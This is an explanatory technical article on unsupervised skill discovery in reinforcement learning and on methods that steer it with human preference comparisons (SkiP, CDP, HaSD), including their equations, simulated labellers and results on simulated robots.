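# Guiding skill discovery with human preference comparisons, and why it needs so many labels

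## Background: discovering skills without rewards and learning from comparisons

Unsupervised skill discovery is a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent, usually a simulated robot, learns many distinct behaviours without being given a task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a formula called a reward function scores what the agent does at each moment, and the agent learns by trial and error to get the highest total score it can. Skill discovery replaces this formula with a reward for variety. The hope is that a robot that can already run, turn and jump will later learn a particular task faster.

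An agent that learns varied skills also learns many that nobody wants, some of them dangerous. Since 2021, several groups have tried to steer skill discovery with human judgements. Usually, a person watches two short recordings of the agent and says which is better. This is partly effective, but it takes many judgements.

Skill discovery and learning from comparisons both address the difficulty of writing reward functions. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards, and others that collect intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal. Skill discovery trains agents without any task reward, while learning from comparisons keeps a reward but has people supply it indirectly, through their choices.

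### One policy, many skills

The environment consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and a rule for how an action turns one state into the next. HalfCheetah, a standard test in the field, simulates a two-legged runner in two dimensions. Its state is a list of numbers for the position, angles and speeds of the runner's body parts, and its actions are torques at the joints. An ordinary policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. For skill discovery, the policy takes a second input, a code $z$, and becomes $\pi(a|s,z)$. At the start of each episode (one run of the simulation, often a few hundred time steps), the training program draws $z$ at random from a fixed distribution $p(z)$ and keeps it fixed until the end. A skill is the behaviour that the policy produces over an episode for a given $z$, so the same network can produce different skills for different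 values of $z$.

The codes can be entries in a short list or points in a continuous space. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) used 16 separate codes for HalfCheetah and points in a plane for Ant, a four-legged robot that can walk in any direction.

After training, the simplest way to use a set of skills is to try them all on a task and keep the best one. A more ambitious approach is to freeze the policy and train a second controller that solves the task by choosing codes for it. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, had such a controller pick a new code $z$ every 25 time steps for Ant. Researchers also want to evaluate skills independently of any task, and they usually do this by measuring coverage, the number of cells in a grid on the floor that the skills visit. Coverage counts all cells equally, including those in places where nobody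 would want a robot to go.

### Rewarding skills for being distinguishable

With no task reward, the policy needs some other signal to learn from. The classic choice is the mutual information between states and codes, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It has two equal forms:

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z|S) = H(S) - H(S|Z)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first form is large when an observer who sees only the robot's state can tell which code the robot is using. The second is large when the skills together visit many different states but each skill visits few. *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2023) follows earlier work in calling these the reverse and forward forms. The two are equal by definition but lead to different algorithms, because the reverse form needs a network that predicts the code from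 the state, while the forward form needs one that predicts states from the code.

The best-known method of the reverse kind is DIAYN, which Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced. Computing the true probability $p(z|s)$ would mean integrating over all states and skills, so DIAYN trains a second network, the discriminator $q(z|s)$, to estimate it. Putting the estimate in place of the true probability gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the policy's reward at each step follows from that bound:

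$$r_z(s) = \log q(z|s) - \log p(z)$$

Suppose there are four equally likely skills, so $p(z) = 1/4$. If the discriminator can do no better than chance in the current state, $q(z|s)$ is also 1/4 and the reward is zero. If it identifies the skill with certainty, the reward is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Training alternates between the two networks. The discriminator learns to recognise skills, and the policy learns to move each skill towards states where it is easy to recognise. DIAYN also gives a bonus for acting as randomly as possible, on the theory that skills with more random movement must stay further apart for the discriminator to recognise them.

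The HalfCheetah skills included running forwards and backwards at various speeds, doing flips, and falling over. Ant learned to jump and to walk in curves. Some skills solved the benchmark task, although the agent had never received the task's reward.

But a robot can reach the maximum of 1.39 without going anywhere. Four skills that each hold one leg at a slightly different angle are just as recognisable as four skills that run north, south, east and west, and holding a leg still is far easier to learn. More generally, Park, Choi and colleagues point out that mutual information does not change when the state space is stretched or shrunk, so it cannot favour large differences over small ones. Eysenbach and colleagues had already seen part of this problem. They noted that a slight difference in states makes two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse, and they added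 the bonus for random action to address this.

The remedy does not seem to have been enough. Park and colleagues measured how far the state moved between the start and end of an episode, and on HalfCheetah and Ant it moved less under DIAYN's skills than under a random policy. In a task where HalfCheetah had to jump hurdles, DIAYN's skills became less useful the longer skill discovery ran. These results seem to conflict with the running and walking reported in the original experiments, but the set-ups differ. The Ant that only struck poses had continuous codes, while the original experiments used a list. Also, if running and posing are both optimal under the objective, training may well produce running in some runs and posing in others.

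One workaround was to show the discriminator only the robot's floor coordinates, so that skills had to differ in where the robot went. This produces locomotion, but it requires someone to choose the coordinates by hand and removes any incentive to learn skills unrelated to location.

### Rewarding skills for travelling far

Distance-maximising skill discovery uses an objective that favours large movements. The most important methods here are LSD, from the 2022 paper on Lipschitz constraints, and METRA, because later work on human guidance builds on them.

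Both train a function $\phi$ that maps each state to a point in a learned space with the same number of dimensions as $z$. The code now works as a direction in that space. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives

$$r = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z$$

which is the distance it has moved in the direction of its code, scaled by the length of $z$. Say that one step moves $\phi$ from $(0,0)$ to $(0.8, 0.3)$. A skill with code $(1,0)$ earns 0.8 for that step, a skill with code $(0,1)$ earns 0.3, and a skill with code $(-1,0)$ loses 0.8. Different codes therefore call for different movements. Over an episode the intermediate positions cancel, and the total depends only on where $\phi$ started and where it ended, so shuttling back and forth earns nothing.

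LSD derives this reward from an older mutual-information objective that compares the first and last states of an episode. Under the paper's assumptions, that objective splits into two terms, one that rewards movement in the direction of $z$ and one that penalises the length of the movement. LSD keeps only the first term.

As it stands, the reward has an obvious loophole. Training could simply inflate $\phi$, so that the tiniest twitch of the robot counts as an enormous displacement. Both methods close the loophole by limiting how far apart $\phi$ may place two states:

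$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(y)\| \le d(x,y)$$

Under this limit, the agent can move $\phi$ a long way only by reaching a state that is distant according to $d$. LSD and METRA define $d$ differently, so they differ in which states count as distant.

LSD uses the Euclidean distance between the two state vectors. This is reasonable when the state is a compact list of coordinates and angles, and on such inputs LSD's Ant travelled far in nearly every direction. It makes much less sense for camera images, because the numerical difference between two pictures is a poor measure of how far the robot has moved.

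METRA instead uses temporal distance, the smallest number of time steps the agent would need to get from one state to the other. The limit then reduces to a rule about neighbouring states: $\phi$ may move by at most 1 per time step. In a 200-step episode $\phi$ can move by at most 200, and only behaviour that ends up 200 steps away from its starting point can use the whole allowance. Temporal distance does not depend on how the state is represented, so it carries over to images. In tests on small camera images of a four-legged robot and a humanoid, METRA was the only one of the methods Park and colleagues compared that learned to move around. (They coloured the floor so that the image revealed the robot's location.)

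The METRA paper acknowledges two limitations. Getting from one state to another can take longer than getting back, as with standing up and falling down, but distances in METRA's learned space are the same in both directions, so they can't exceed the shorter of the two times. METRA also rewards only skills that move in a straight line through the learned space, which may make the skills somewhat less varied.

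### Why diversity alone is not enough

Distance-maximising methods fixed the problem of static skills but made another problem easier to see. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) describe a cheetah robot that learns to roll in all directions. When they trained METRA on HalfCheetah with ordinary state inputs, the robot rolled over at least half the time. With camera images, it flipped in more than 70% of episodes.

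The step reward explains why. Rolling to the right takes the cheetah far from where it began, so $\phi$ can move a long way, and rolling to the left takes it just as far in the opposite direction. Running would earn the same kind of reward, so the formula doesn't distinguish it from rolling, even though rolling would wreck a physical robot.

Yang and colleagues ran each method only three times, and METRA was the baseline they hoped to beat, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The behaviour itself is not in doubt, since the LSD paper had already reported that HalfCheetah learned to roll forward and backward, and that two of the sixteen skills in one Ant run were flips. The paper reasonably presented this as a success, because its aim was a wide range of dynamic behaviour.

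Whether a flip is a good skill depends on what somebody wants from the robot, which can't be determined from the states or the physics. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) deliberately taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, using about an hour of human feedback. Whether a place is good to visit also depends on what people want. In another of Yang and colleagues' experiments, METRA sent Ant in every direction, including into the southern half of the floor, which the experimenters had decided to treat as off limits. Hussonnois and colleagues give the more alarming example of a cooking robot that practises diverse skills with a kitchen knife, some of which harm people. Under the objective, the knife's position relative to a person is just another quantity to vary.

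Hand-picked features do not solve this. Restricting the discriminator to floor coordinates makes the skills differ in location, but an agent can still vary its location in harmful ways. Expert demonstrations could show the agent what is acceptable, but they take a lot of work to collect, and a small set of them tends to narrow the range of skills. The methods need a low-effort way for a person to tell good behaviour from bad while the agent is still learning, and comparisons looked like a good candidate.

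### Learning a reward from comparisons

Inferring an agent's objective from choices between behaviours predates its use in skill discovery. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the idea to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. Christiano and colleagues then made it work with deep neural networks, and later versions of their method became a standard part of training language models.

Their set-up runs three processes in parallel. The first records the policy acting in the environment. The second cuts one- to two-second segments from the recordings and shows them to a person in pairs. The third fits a reward model to the answers collected so far. This model is a network $\hat r(s,a)$ that assigns a number to each state and action, and the policy trains on the rewards it predicts.

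Each comparison yields a label $y$, which is $(1,0)$ if the person prefers the first segment, $(0,1)$ if they prefer the second, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie. If the person cannot compare the segments, the program discards the pair.

To learn numbers from such labels, one needs an assumption about how numbers give rise to choices. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking from pairwise comparisons. It adds up the predicted rewards over each segment and turns the two sums into a probability:

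$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means that the labeller prefers the first segment, $\sigma^1$, to the second, $\sigma^2$. If the rewards sum to 3 for the first segment and 2 for the second, the model predicts that the labeller will choose the first with probability $e^3/(e^3+e^2)$, or about 73% of the time.

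Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the cross-entropy loss over the set $D$ of all labelled pairs:

$$L = -\sum_{(\sigma^1,\sigma^2,y) \in D} \Big( y(1)\log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + y(2)\log P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

In the example, if the person chooses the first segment, that pair adds $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31, to the loss. If they choose the second, it adds about 1.31, and training makes a larger change to the rewards, lowering them along the first segment and raising them along the second. If they call it a tie, training moves the two sums closer together.

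The formula depends only on the difference between the sums. Sums of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, so comparisons can't show whether both segments were excellent or both were terrible. Because comparisons don't fix a zero point for the reward, Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread. To allow for carelessness, they also assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time. With that correction, the 73% becomes 71%, and the prediction can't exceed 95%, however large the difference in reward.

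A label also applies to a whole segment, so the reward model has to infer which moments led to the preference. This is harder for longer segments, but very short ones can yield less helpful labels. Christiano and colleagues found that comparing clips took people hardly more time than comparing single states and produced considerably more helpful labels.

The methods that brought comparisons into skill discovery use this approach nearly unchanged. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana used the same formula and loss in 2023 and again in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025).

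### Simulated labellers

Most experiments in this literature use a simulated labeller instead of a person. The labeller is a program that answers each comparison query using a hand-written reward or rule, and the learning agent sees only the answers. For example, in the main experiments of *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois and colleagues generated the answers from a reward function they wrote to represent the annotator's preferences. They tested real human feedback separately.

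There are good practical reasons for this. People are slow, and comparing several methods fairly takes many training runs. A hidden reward also lets the experimenter compute how much reward the agent earned by the end of a run, a number that doesn't exist when a real person makes the comparisons.

The simplest simulated labeller adds up the hidden reward over each segment and always picks the larger sum. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) objected that nobody judges like that, and built a benchmark with imperfect simulated labellers. The table shows how these labellers treat the pair from the earlier example, whose hidden rewards sum to 3 and 2.

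| Simulated labeller | Rule | Answer for sums of 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the larger sum | Always the first |
| Stochastic | Draws its answer from the Bradley–Terry formula | The first, 73% of the time |
| Mistake | Flips the oracle's answer 10% of the time | The first, 90% of the time |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the sums differ by less than a threshold | A tie if the threshold is above 1, otherwise the first |
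| Skip | Gives no answer if both sums fall below a threshold | No answer if the threshold is above 3, otherwise the first |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the segment | Depends on when each segment earned its reward |

The thresholds usually change as the agent improves. *RIME* (2024), a paper on learning from noisy preferences, follows earlier practice and declares a tie when the total rewards of two segments differ by less than a tenth of the current policy's average reward over the same length of time.

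When Lee and colleagues ran two leading preference-learning algorithms with these labellers, both did fairly well as long as the labels were correct. Ties and skipped queries did no harm, and they helped on a four-legged walking task. But both algorithms often performed poorly with the stochastic labeller and the one that makes mistakes, because these sometimes give wrong labels. People make mistakes too, so a method's results with an oracle are a weak guide to how well it will work with them.

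The reward model also assumes that people's preferences depend on summed reward. A simulated labeller that compares summed rewards follows this assumption by design, so an experiment that uses one cannot show whether people do, and they may not. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites 2022 work by Knox and others, which found that differences in regret predict human choices better than differences in summed reward. Regret is the amount by which behaviour falls short of the best that was possible from where it started. For example, the cheetah might start at full speed and slow to a halt in one segment, and start at rest and accelerate smoothly in another. If the hidden reward is speed, the first segment may well have the larger sum, yet many people would prefer the second.

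Real people are not always worse teachers than programs. Christiano and colleagues used both paid contractors and a synthetic oracle, and on some tasks the agents that learned from the contractors outperformed agents trained directly on the true reward. Their explanation was that human answers may give the agent a better-shaped reward, one that credits partial progress where the official formula does not.

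## The first methods: preferences over recorded data and over regions, 2021–2023

Skill Preferences (SkiP) and Controlled Diversity with Preference (CDP) are the two earliest methods that use human preferences in skill learning. SkiP starts from existing recordings of a robot and uses human labels to determine which of them the robot should imitate. CDP collects comparisons while the agent explores, without any initial recordings, and uses the answers to determine which parts of the environment the agent's skills should reach.

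### SkiP: choosing what to imitate

Before *Skill Preferences* (SkiP; Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2021), researchers had extracted skills from recordings by training a network to reproduce short stretches of recorded behaviour. An agent facing a new task could then choose among whole movements instead of single motor commands. SkiP addresses two problems with this approach. The network copies whatever the recordings contain, so it needs clean demonstrations of relevant behaviour, which are rarely available. Somebody also has to write a reward function for every new task. Human comparisons could replace the reward function, but they had worked mainly on short or repetitive tasks, and tasks with several steps required an impractical number of labels. SkiP uses human labels first to filter the recordings and then to supply the reward.

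In the first phase, the labeller looks at a sample of the recordings one at a time and marks each as preferred ($y = 1$) or not ($y = 0$). Despite the method's name, these labels are not comparisons, since each one concerns a single recording. A classifier $P(\tau)$ learns from them to estimate the probability that the labeller would approve of a recording $\tau$. Its training maximises

$$y \log P(\tau) + (1-y) \log (1 - P(\tau))$$

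over the labelled sample, after which the classifier can score all the recordings that nobody has looked at.

The skills come from a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress data and then reconstruct it. The encoder $q(z|\tau)$ turns ten time steps of states and actions, $\tau$, into a code $z$. The decoder $p(\mathbf{a}|s,z)$ is trained to reproduce the ten actions, $\mathbf{a}$, from the code and the starting state $s$. After training, anyone can choose a code and have the robot perform the corresponding movement. A skill in SkiP therefore lasts ten steps, not a whole episode, and a longer behaviour is a chain of codes.

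An ordinary autoencoder of this kind treats all recordings alike. SkiP weights each one by the classifier's output:

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\, z \sim q(z|\tau)} \Big[ P(\tau) \big( \log p(\mathbf{a}|s,z) + \lambda\,(\log p(z) - \log q(z|\tau)) \big) \Big]$$

The first term inside the brackets is large when the decoder reproduces the recorded actions. The second keeps the codes close to a normal distribution $p(z)$, so that a code drawn from that distribution will decode to a sensible movement. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two terms. If the classifier gives one recording 0.9 and another 0.1, the first recording counts nine times as much in training.

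The weighting follows from a more general problem. Wang and colleagues wanted a distribution over action sequences that gives more probability to recordings with a high score $\omega(\tau)$ but stays within a fixed distance of the distribution in the data. The solution multiplies each sequence's probability in the data by $\exp(\omega(\tau)/T)$, where the temperature $T$ controls how far the result may depart from the data. They set $\omega(\tau) = \log P(\tau)$, which makes the multiplier $P(\tau)^{1/T}$. A temperature of 1 gives the weight in the formula above. Halving it would change the ratio of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1.

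In the second phase, the agent learns a particular task by choosing codes. It picks a code $z$ based on the current state, the decoder carries out ten actions, and the agent picks again. The reward model learns from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, but it scores pairs of states and codes, $\hat r(s,z)$, instead of states and actions. Each segment contained five codes, or fifty time steps, so the labeller saw a fairly long stretch of behaviour while the reward model had to divide credit among only five decisions. The program requested comparisons in batches of 128, and after updating the reward model it rescored all the agent's stored experience.

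### The kitchen experiments

Wang and colleagues tested SkiP on a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, taken from D4RL, a public collection of reinforcement-learning data sets. To make the data messy, they mixed 601 expert recordings, in which the arm does things like open the microwave and operate the stove, with 601 recordings of random movement. The labels for the first phase covered 10% of these, or 120 recordings. The easiest of the six tasks had one step, such as moving the kettle, and the hardest had three steps in sequence.

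A simulated labeller answered all the queries. In the first phase, it marked each recording as structured or noisy. In the second, it chose the segment that brought the kitchen closer to its state when the task is finished.

The comparison methods all had cleaner recordings than SkiP, and two of them also had the true reward.

| Method | Recorded data | Source of reward | What the agent chooses |
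|---|---|---|---|
| SkiP | Half expert and half random, plus 120 labels | Comparisons | Skills |
| Atomic Preferences | Expert only | Comparisons | Single actions |
| Flat Prior | Expert only | True task reward | Single actions |
| SPiRL | Expert only | True task reward | Skills |

Atomic Preferences adapts PEBBLE, a leading algorithm for learning from comparisons. SPiRL, an earlier skill-extraction method, served as an upper limit for SkiP because it was given everything that SkiP had to infer from labels.

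SkiP solved most of the tasks, but neither single-action method did. SkiP eventually performed as well as SPiRL on five of the six tasks. Most tasks took between 300 and 1,000 comparisons, depending on their complexity, and tripling the number of labels made little difference.

Both uses of human labels mattered. When Wang and colleagues skipped the filtering and trained the autoencoder on all recordings equally, the agent failed all six tasks, even though it still received comparisons in the second phase. They also tested a version that kept the filtering but replaced the comparisons with yes-or-no labels for whether the arm had completed a step of the task. With the same number of queries, it did worse than the full method on five of the six tasks, probably because the label is always "no" until the arm first completes a step, whereas a comparison can show which of two failed attempts came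 closer.

The first phase used only 120 labels, which do not have to be collected again for each task because one set of skills serves all six. But the labels only had to distinguish an expert's movements from random ones, which a person can do at a glance. Wang and colleagues suggest that this phase needed fewer labels because separating structured from noisy behaviour in a fixed data set is easier than judging progress on a task. The data contained no competent but unwanted behaviour, such as an arm opening the microwave by wrenching the door. Unsupervised skill discovery produces a lot of such behaviour, including HalfCheetah's rolling.

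SkiP also does nothing to encourage variety. Its skills are as varied as the recordings, which somebody must make beforehand. If a new robot has to find out for itself what it can do, people have to provide the labels while it explores.

### CDP: restricting diversity to a preferred region

Hussonnois and colleagues designed CDP for this situation. It still pushes skills to differ as much as possible, but only within the part of the state space that people like. CDP infers the boundary of this region from comparisons, because it is hard to draw by hand when a state is a long list of joint angles and speeds.

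It fits a reward model in the usual way, except that the model scores states alone, without actions. It then rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and keeps every state that reaches a threshold $\beta$:

$$\hat S = \{ s \in S : \hat r(s) \ge \beta \}$$

The set $\hat S$ is the preferred region. With $\beta = 0.9$, it contains only states whose predicted reward is close to the highest, while $\beta = 0.1$ excludes only the states with the lowest predicted reward.

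The threshold has a weakness that Hussonnois and colleagues do not discuss. Comparisons don't fix a zero point for the reward, so a score of 0.9 means only that a state is near the top of the range. If the rescaling gives the best available state a score of 1, the preferred region always contains at least one state, even when the agent has not yet done anything a person would approve of, as may well be the case early in training.

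The agent cannot know the whole region at the start, because it has visited only a small part of the environment. CDP therefore builds up its estimate in a loop of four steps:

1. The program shows the labeller pairs of segments from the agent's stored experience and updates the reward model.
2. It scores the stored states and keeps those that reach the threshold.
3. It trains a network to divide the kept states among the skills.
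4. It trains the policy to explore, with a reward that draws it towards the preferred region, and stores the new experience.

As the agent reaches better states, the next round of comparisons covers them too, and the estimate of the region improves. When exploration ends, a final stage trains the skills that the user will keep.

This structure comes from Explore, Discover and Learn (EDL), a 2020 framework by Campos and others. EDL first collects states, then assigns them to skills, and then trains a policy to reach those states. It separates these stages because earlier methods, which did all three at once, explored poorly. CDP instead assigns states to skills during the exploration stage, and only within the preferred region.

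### Dividing the region among skills

The network in the third step is a vector-quantised variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE. Like SkiP's autoencoder, it compresses its input and reconstructs it, but the compressed version must be one of a short list of vectors called a codebook. The encoder turns a state $s$ into a vector $z_e(s)$. The program replaces this with the closest codebook vector $e$, from which the decoder tries to reconstruct $s$. The skill code $z$ is the position of $e$ in the codebook, so all states mapped to the same codebook vector belong to the same skill.

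Training makes three quantities small at once:

$$L = -\log q(s|z) + \|\mathrm{sg}[z_e(s)] - e\| + \lambda \|z_e(s) - \mathrm{sg}[e]\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, where $q(s|z)$ is the probability the decoder assigns to the true state given only the code. The second term moves the codebook vector towards the encoder's output, and the third moves the encoder's output towards the codebook vector. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that the quantity in brackets is held fixed, so each of these two terms moves only one vector.

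CDP controls diversity by changing the states that the VQ-VAE trains on. Suppose a robot with four skills moves around a square room. If the VQ-VAE trains on states from the whole room, the best reconstruction comes from placing one code in the middle of each quarter. If it trains only on states from the top right quarter, the four codes spread out within that quarter, and every skill gets a target there.

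The final stage then trains the policy with the reward

$$r(s,z) = \log q(s|z)$$

which is highest at the state that the decoder considers most likely for the code $z$. If $q$ is a Gaussian of fixed width, which is a common choice, this amounts to a penalty on the squared distance between the agent and its skill's target.

### Exploring with a three-part reward

During exploration the policy trains on a different reward:

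$$r_z(s) = \hat r(s) - \log \rho_z(s) + \log q(s|z)$$

The first term is the learned preference reward, which draws the agent towards states that people like. The second term depends on $\rho_z(s)$, which measures how often the policy visits state $s$ while running skill $z$, and is larger for states it visits less often. If the skill visits one state a tenth as often as another, this term is larger by $\log 10$, or about 2.3, for the less visited state. The third term comes from the VQ-VAE and draws each skill towards its own part of the preferred region.

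Hussonnois and colleagues adapted this formula from state marginal matching (SMM), a 2019 exploration method by Lisa Lee and others. SMM trains a policy to visit states with frequencies that match a target distribution $p^*(s)$, and its reward contains $\log p^*(s)$ where CDP's has $\hat r(s)$. SMM also uses DIAYN's diversity term, which rewards a skill for being recognisable anywhere in the environment, while CDP rewards this only within the preferred region.

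### Making skills differ in ways that people notice

Skills confined to a region can still differ only in trivial ways. They can end up as static poses, as DIAYN's did, unless someone hand-picks the features in which they must differ.

CDP gets the features from the reward model instead. A neural network processes its input in layers, and the last hidden layer is the list of numbers from which the output layer computes the final score. One can therefore write the reward model as

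$$\hat r(s) = h(f(s))$$

where $f$ stands for all layers up to the last hidden one and $h$ for the output layer. CDP trains the VQ-VAE on $f(s)$ in place of $s$, so the skills have to differ in the numbers that the reward model uses to predict preferences. Hussonnois and colleagues call this the preferred latent representation. It costs no extra labels or training, because the reward model already exists.

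They reasoned that if a person's preferences can be computed from a layer, that layer should contain the features that matter to the person. This is plausible, although nothing in the training forces the layer to drop features that don't matter. The risk that the layer keeps too little information seems more serious. Its purpose is to predict a single number, the reward, so skills that differ in this layer may differ mainly in how much reward they earn. In that case, the less rewarding skills add variety only by being worse.

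Hussonnois (2023), in *A Toolkit for Encouraging Safe Diversity in Skill Discovery*, a summary of his doctoral research, went further and suggested that learning the diversity objective from people might be more practical than inventing a new formula for each kind of task. He noted that methods such as LSD typically find skills that head steadily in one direction and never find ones that move in circles or zigzags. Travelling far suits a walking robot, but a robot that handles objects benefits more from moving them in different ways, so each kind of task may need its own kind of diversity.

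### What CDP achieved

The first experiments took place in a simulated room with walls. The agent started in the middle, saw only its two coordinates, and had 100 steps per episode. The simulated labeller's hidden reward decreased as the agent got farther from a goal in the top right corner.

Hussonnois and colleagues first tested CDP in an idealised setting, where they assumed that exploration had already covered the whole room and gave CDP the true reward instead of a learned one. EDL spread its skills evenly over the room, while all of CDP's skills went to the top right corner. This confirms that the VQ-VAE places the skills inside whatever region it receives. The test involved no comparisons, so it is not evidence that comparisons can find the region.

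A second test dropped both assumptions. It compared CDP with ordinary SMM and with a version of SMM that used the learned preference reward as its target. CDP's agent collected the most hidden reward on average, and its skills tended to end in or near the preferred corner, while the other two methods' skills were spread more evenly around the room. Hussonnois and colleagues concede that the comparison with ordinary SMM is unfair, since that method didn't use the labeller's preferences. The comparison with the modified SMM is more informative. It also used the learned preferences, but its skills still didn't concentrate on the corner, so CDP's extra benefit seems to come from assigning the skills to the preferred region.

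The formulas suggest a reason. Using $\hat r(s)$ in place of $\log p^*(s)$ asks the agent to visit each state in proportion to $e^{\hat r(s)}$. If $\hat r$ runs from 0 to 1 here, as it does for the threshold, the best state in the room should get only about 2.7 times as many visits as the worst. This effect is weak, and the VQ-VAE term adds a stronger one.

In the harder test, on HalfCheetah, the hidden reward was the standard one multiplied by −1, so the simulated labeller preferred a cheetah that ran backwards as far as possible. When the VQ-VAE trained on the full state, the cheetah learned nothing relevant. With the preferred latent representation, it learned to run backwards at a range of speeds. The result looked similar to the one Hussonnois and colleagues got when they explicitly made the VQ-VAE use velocity. The preferred latent representation also worked in the room, although the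 agent's paths were noisier than before.

The cheetah result is the best evidence for CDP, because the reward model found a useful feature that a person would otherwise have had to specify. But it also supports the worry about the hidden layer, because the skills differ in backward speed, which is what the labeller was rewarding. For a labeller who wants the cheetah to go as far as possible, the slow skills are worse than the fast ones. The experiment doesn't show whether CDP could find skills that are different and equally good, such as a backward gallop and a backward crawl for somebody who likes both.

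### Choosing the threshold

The threshold $\beta$ determines how strictly the preferences limit the skills. Hussonnois and colleagues tried values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in the room. With 0.1, some skills had targets far from the goal, while with 0.9 all the targets were close to it.

HalfCheetah's behaviour was less predictable. With thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the cheetah travelled farther as the threshold rose, but its speeds varied most at 0.5. At 0.9, only fast running qualified, so the skills were all alike. At 0.3, slow movement qualified too, but the skills still varied less than at 0.5 because most covered short distances, which are easier to learn. Hussonnois and colleagues recommend 0.5 to users who want an even spread of skills and a higher value to those who care more about the task.

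A user has no obvious way to find the right threshold without trying several. The threshold affects which states the agent explores, and hence which segments the labeller sees, so each new value may require a new training run with new comparisons. A simulated labeller can provide these without human effort, but a person would have to answer a new set of questions.

The paper doesn't report how many comparisons CDP used, so the work this would take is hard to estimate. Hussonnois and colleagues argue that CDP should need fewer queries than an undirected method, because it keeps drawing segments from areas that the reward model already rates highly. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the number of labels. No person labelled anything in the experiments, and the preferences were very simple, with one favoured corner and one favoured direction of movement. In *Leveraging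 Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) were more sceptical, describing preference-based skill discovery methods, including CDP, as inefficient in their use of feedback.

### Approved places, unwanted routes

CDP has a more basic flaw, which Hussonnois and colleagues pointed out in 2025 when they introduced their next method, Human-Aligned Skill Discovery (HaSD). CDP guides skills toward regions that people prefer, but an agent can reach those regions in ways people dislike. The paper's example is a humanoid robot that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back, when the person who ordered it would rather the robot used its hands.

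Hussonnois and colleagues demonstrated the flaw by running CDP in a round room with four hazardous areas. The agent started in the centre and had 75 steps. The simulated labeller preferred paths that went far from the start and avoided the hazards. CDP learned skills that aimed for a variety of safe places, but some of them took the agent through hazards on the way. CDP did worse than HaSD on coverage and hidden reward considered together, and even worse than LSD, which received no preference labels. Hussonnois and colleagues were promoting HaSD, but they had also invented CDP, so they are unlikely to have run it badly.

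This can happen because CDP's reward in the final stage is $\log q(s|z)$ alone, which depends only on how well the agent's current state matches its skill's target. The reward model learns that hazardous states are bad, and the threshold keeps them out of the preferred region, so no skill has its target in a hazard. During exploration, the term $\hat r(s)$ also discourages the agent from entering one, but the final-stage reward omits this term.

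For example, a target might be ten steps from the centre, with a hazard halfway along the straight line and a safe detour that takes fourteen steps. An agent that walks through the hazard reaches the target four steps sooner and collects the highest reward for those four steps, while an agent on the detour is still further away and earns less. The final stage of training therefore favours the path through the hazard, even if the labeller preferred the detour in every comparison.

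## Preferences over whole trajectories, 2025

Hussonnois and colleagues designed Human-aligned Skill Discovery (HaSD) to apply preferences to an agent's whole route as well as its endpoint. At every time step, the policy earns one reward for travelling in the direction of its code and another for behaving in a way the labeller likes. Unlike CDP, HaSD has no preferred region or codebook.

### Adding two rewards

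The formal objective is a pair of quantities to maximise together:

$$\max_\pi \big( I(S;Z),\ \Pr(\zeta) \big)$$

The first objective is the mutual information between states and codes. In the second, $\zeta$ is the set of preferences the labeller has expressed, and $\Pr(\zeta)$ is the probability that the policy's behaviour satisfies them. Usually no single policy maximises both objectives, because the policy with the most varied behaviour is not the one most likely to satisfy the preferences.

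HaSD replaces each quantity with a reward that a program can compute. For diversity it uses the distance-maximising reward, in LSD's version. For preferences it uses a reward model $\hat r$, which it trains on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. The policy trains on a weighted sum of the two:

$$r^{\text{HaSD}} = \alpha\, r^{\text{Ha}} + r^{\text{DSD}}, \qquad r^{\text{Ha}} = \hat r(s,a), \qquad r^{\text{DSD}} = (\phi(s') - \phi(s))^\top z$$

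The number $\alpha$ sets how much the preferences count. The labeller still compares short segments (25 time steps in the simplest environment and 50 in the others). But the reward model scores every step of every skill, so a bad stretch in the middle of a route lowers the total score.

The total diversity reward over an episode depends only on where $\phi$ starts and ends, so a detour doesn't reduce it if the agent finishes just as far away. The alignment reward adds up step by step, so ten steps in a hazard lose about ten times as much reward as one. But because an episode has a fixed number of steps, an agent that goes round a hazard will often finish less far away than one that goes through it. Whether the detour is worth it then depends on $\alpha$.

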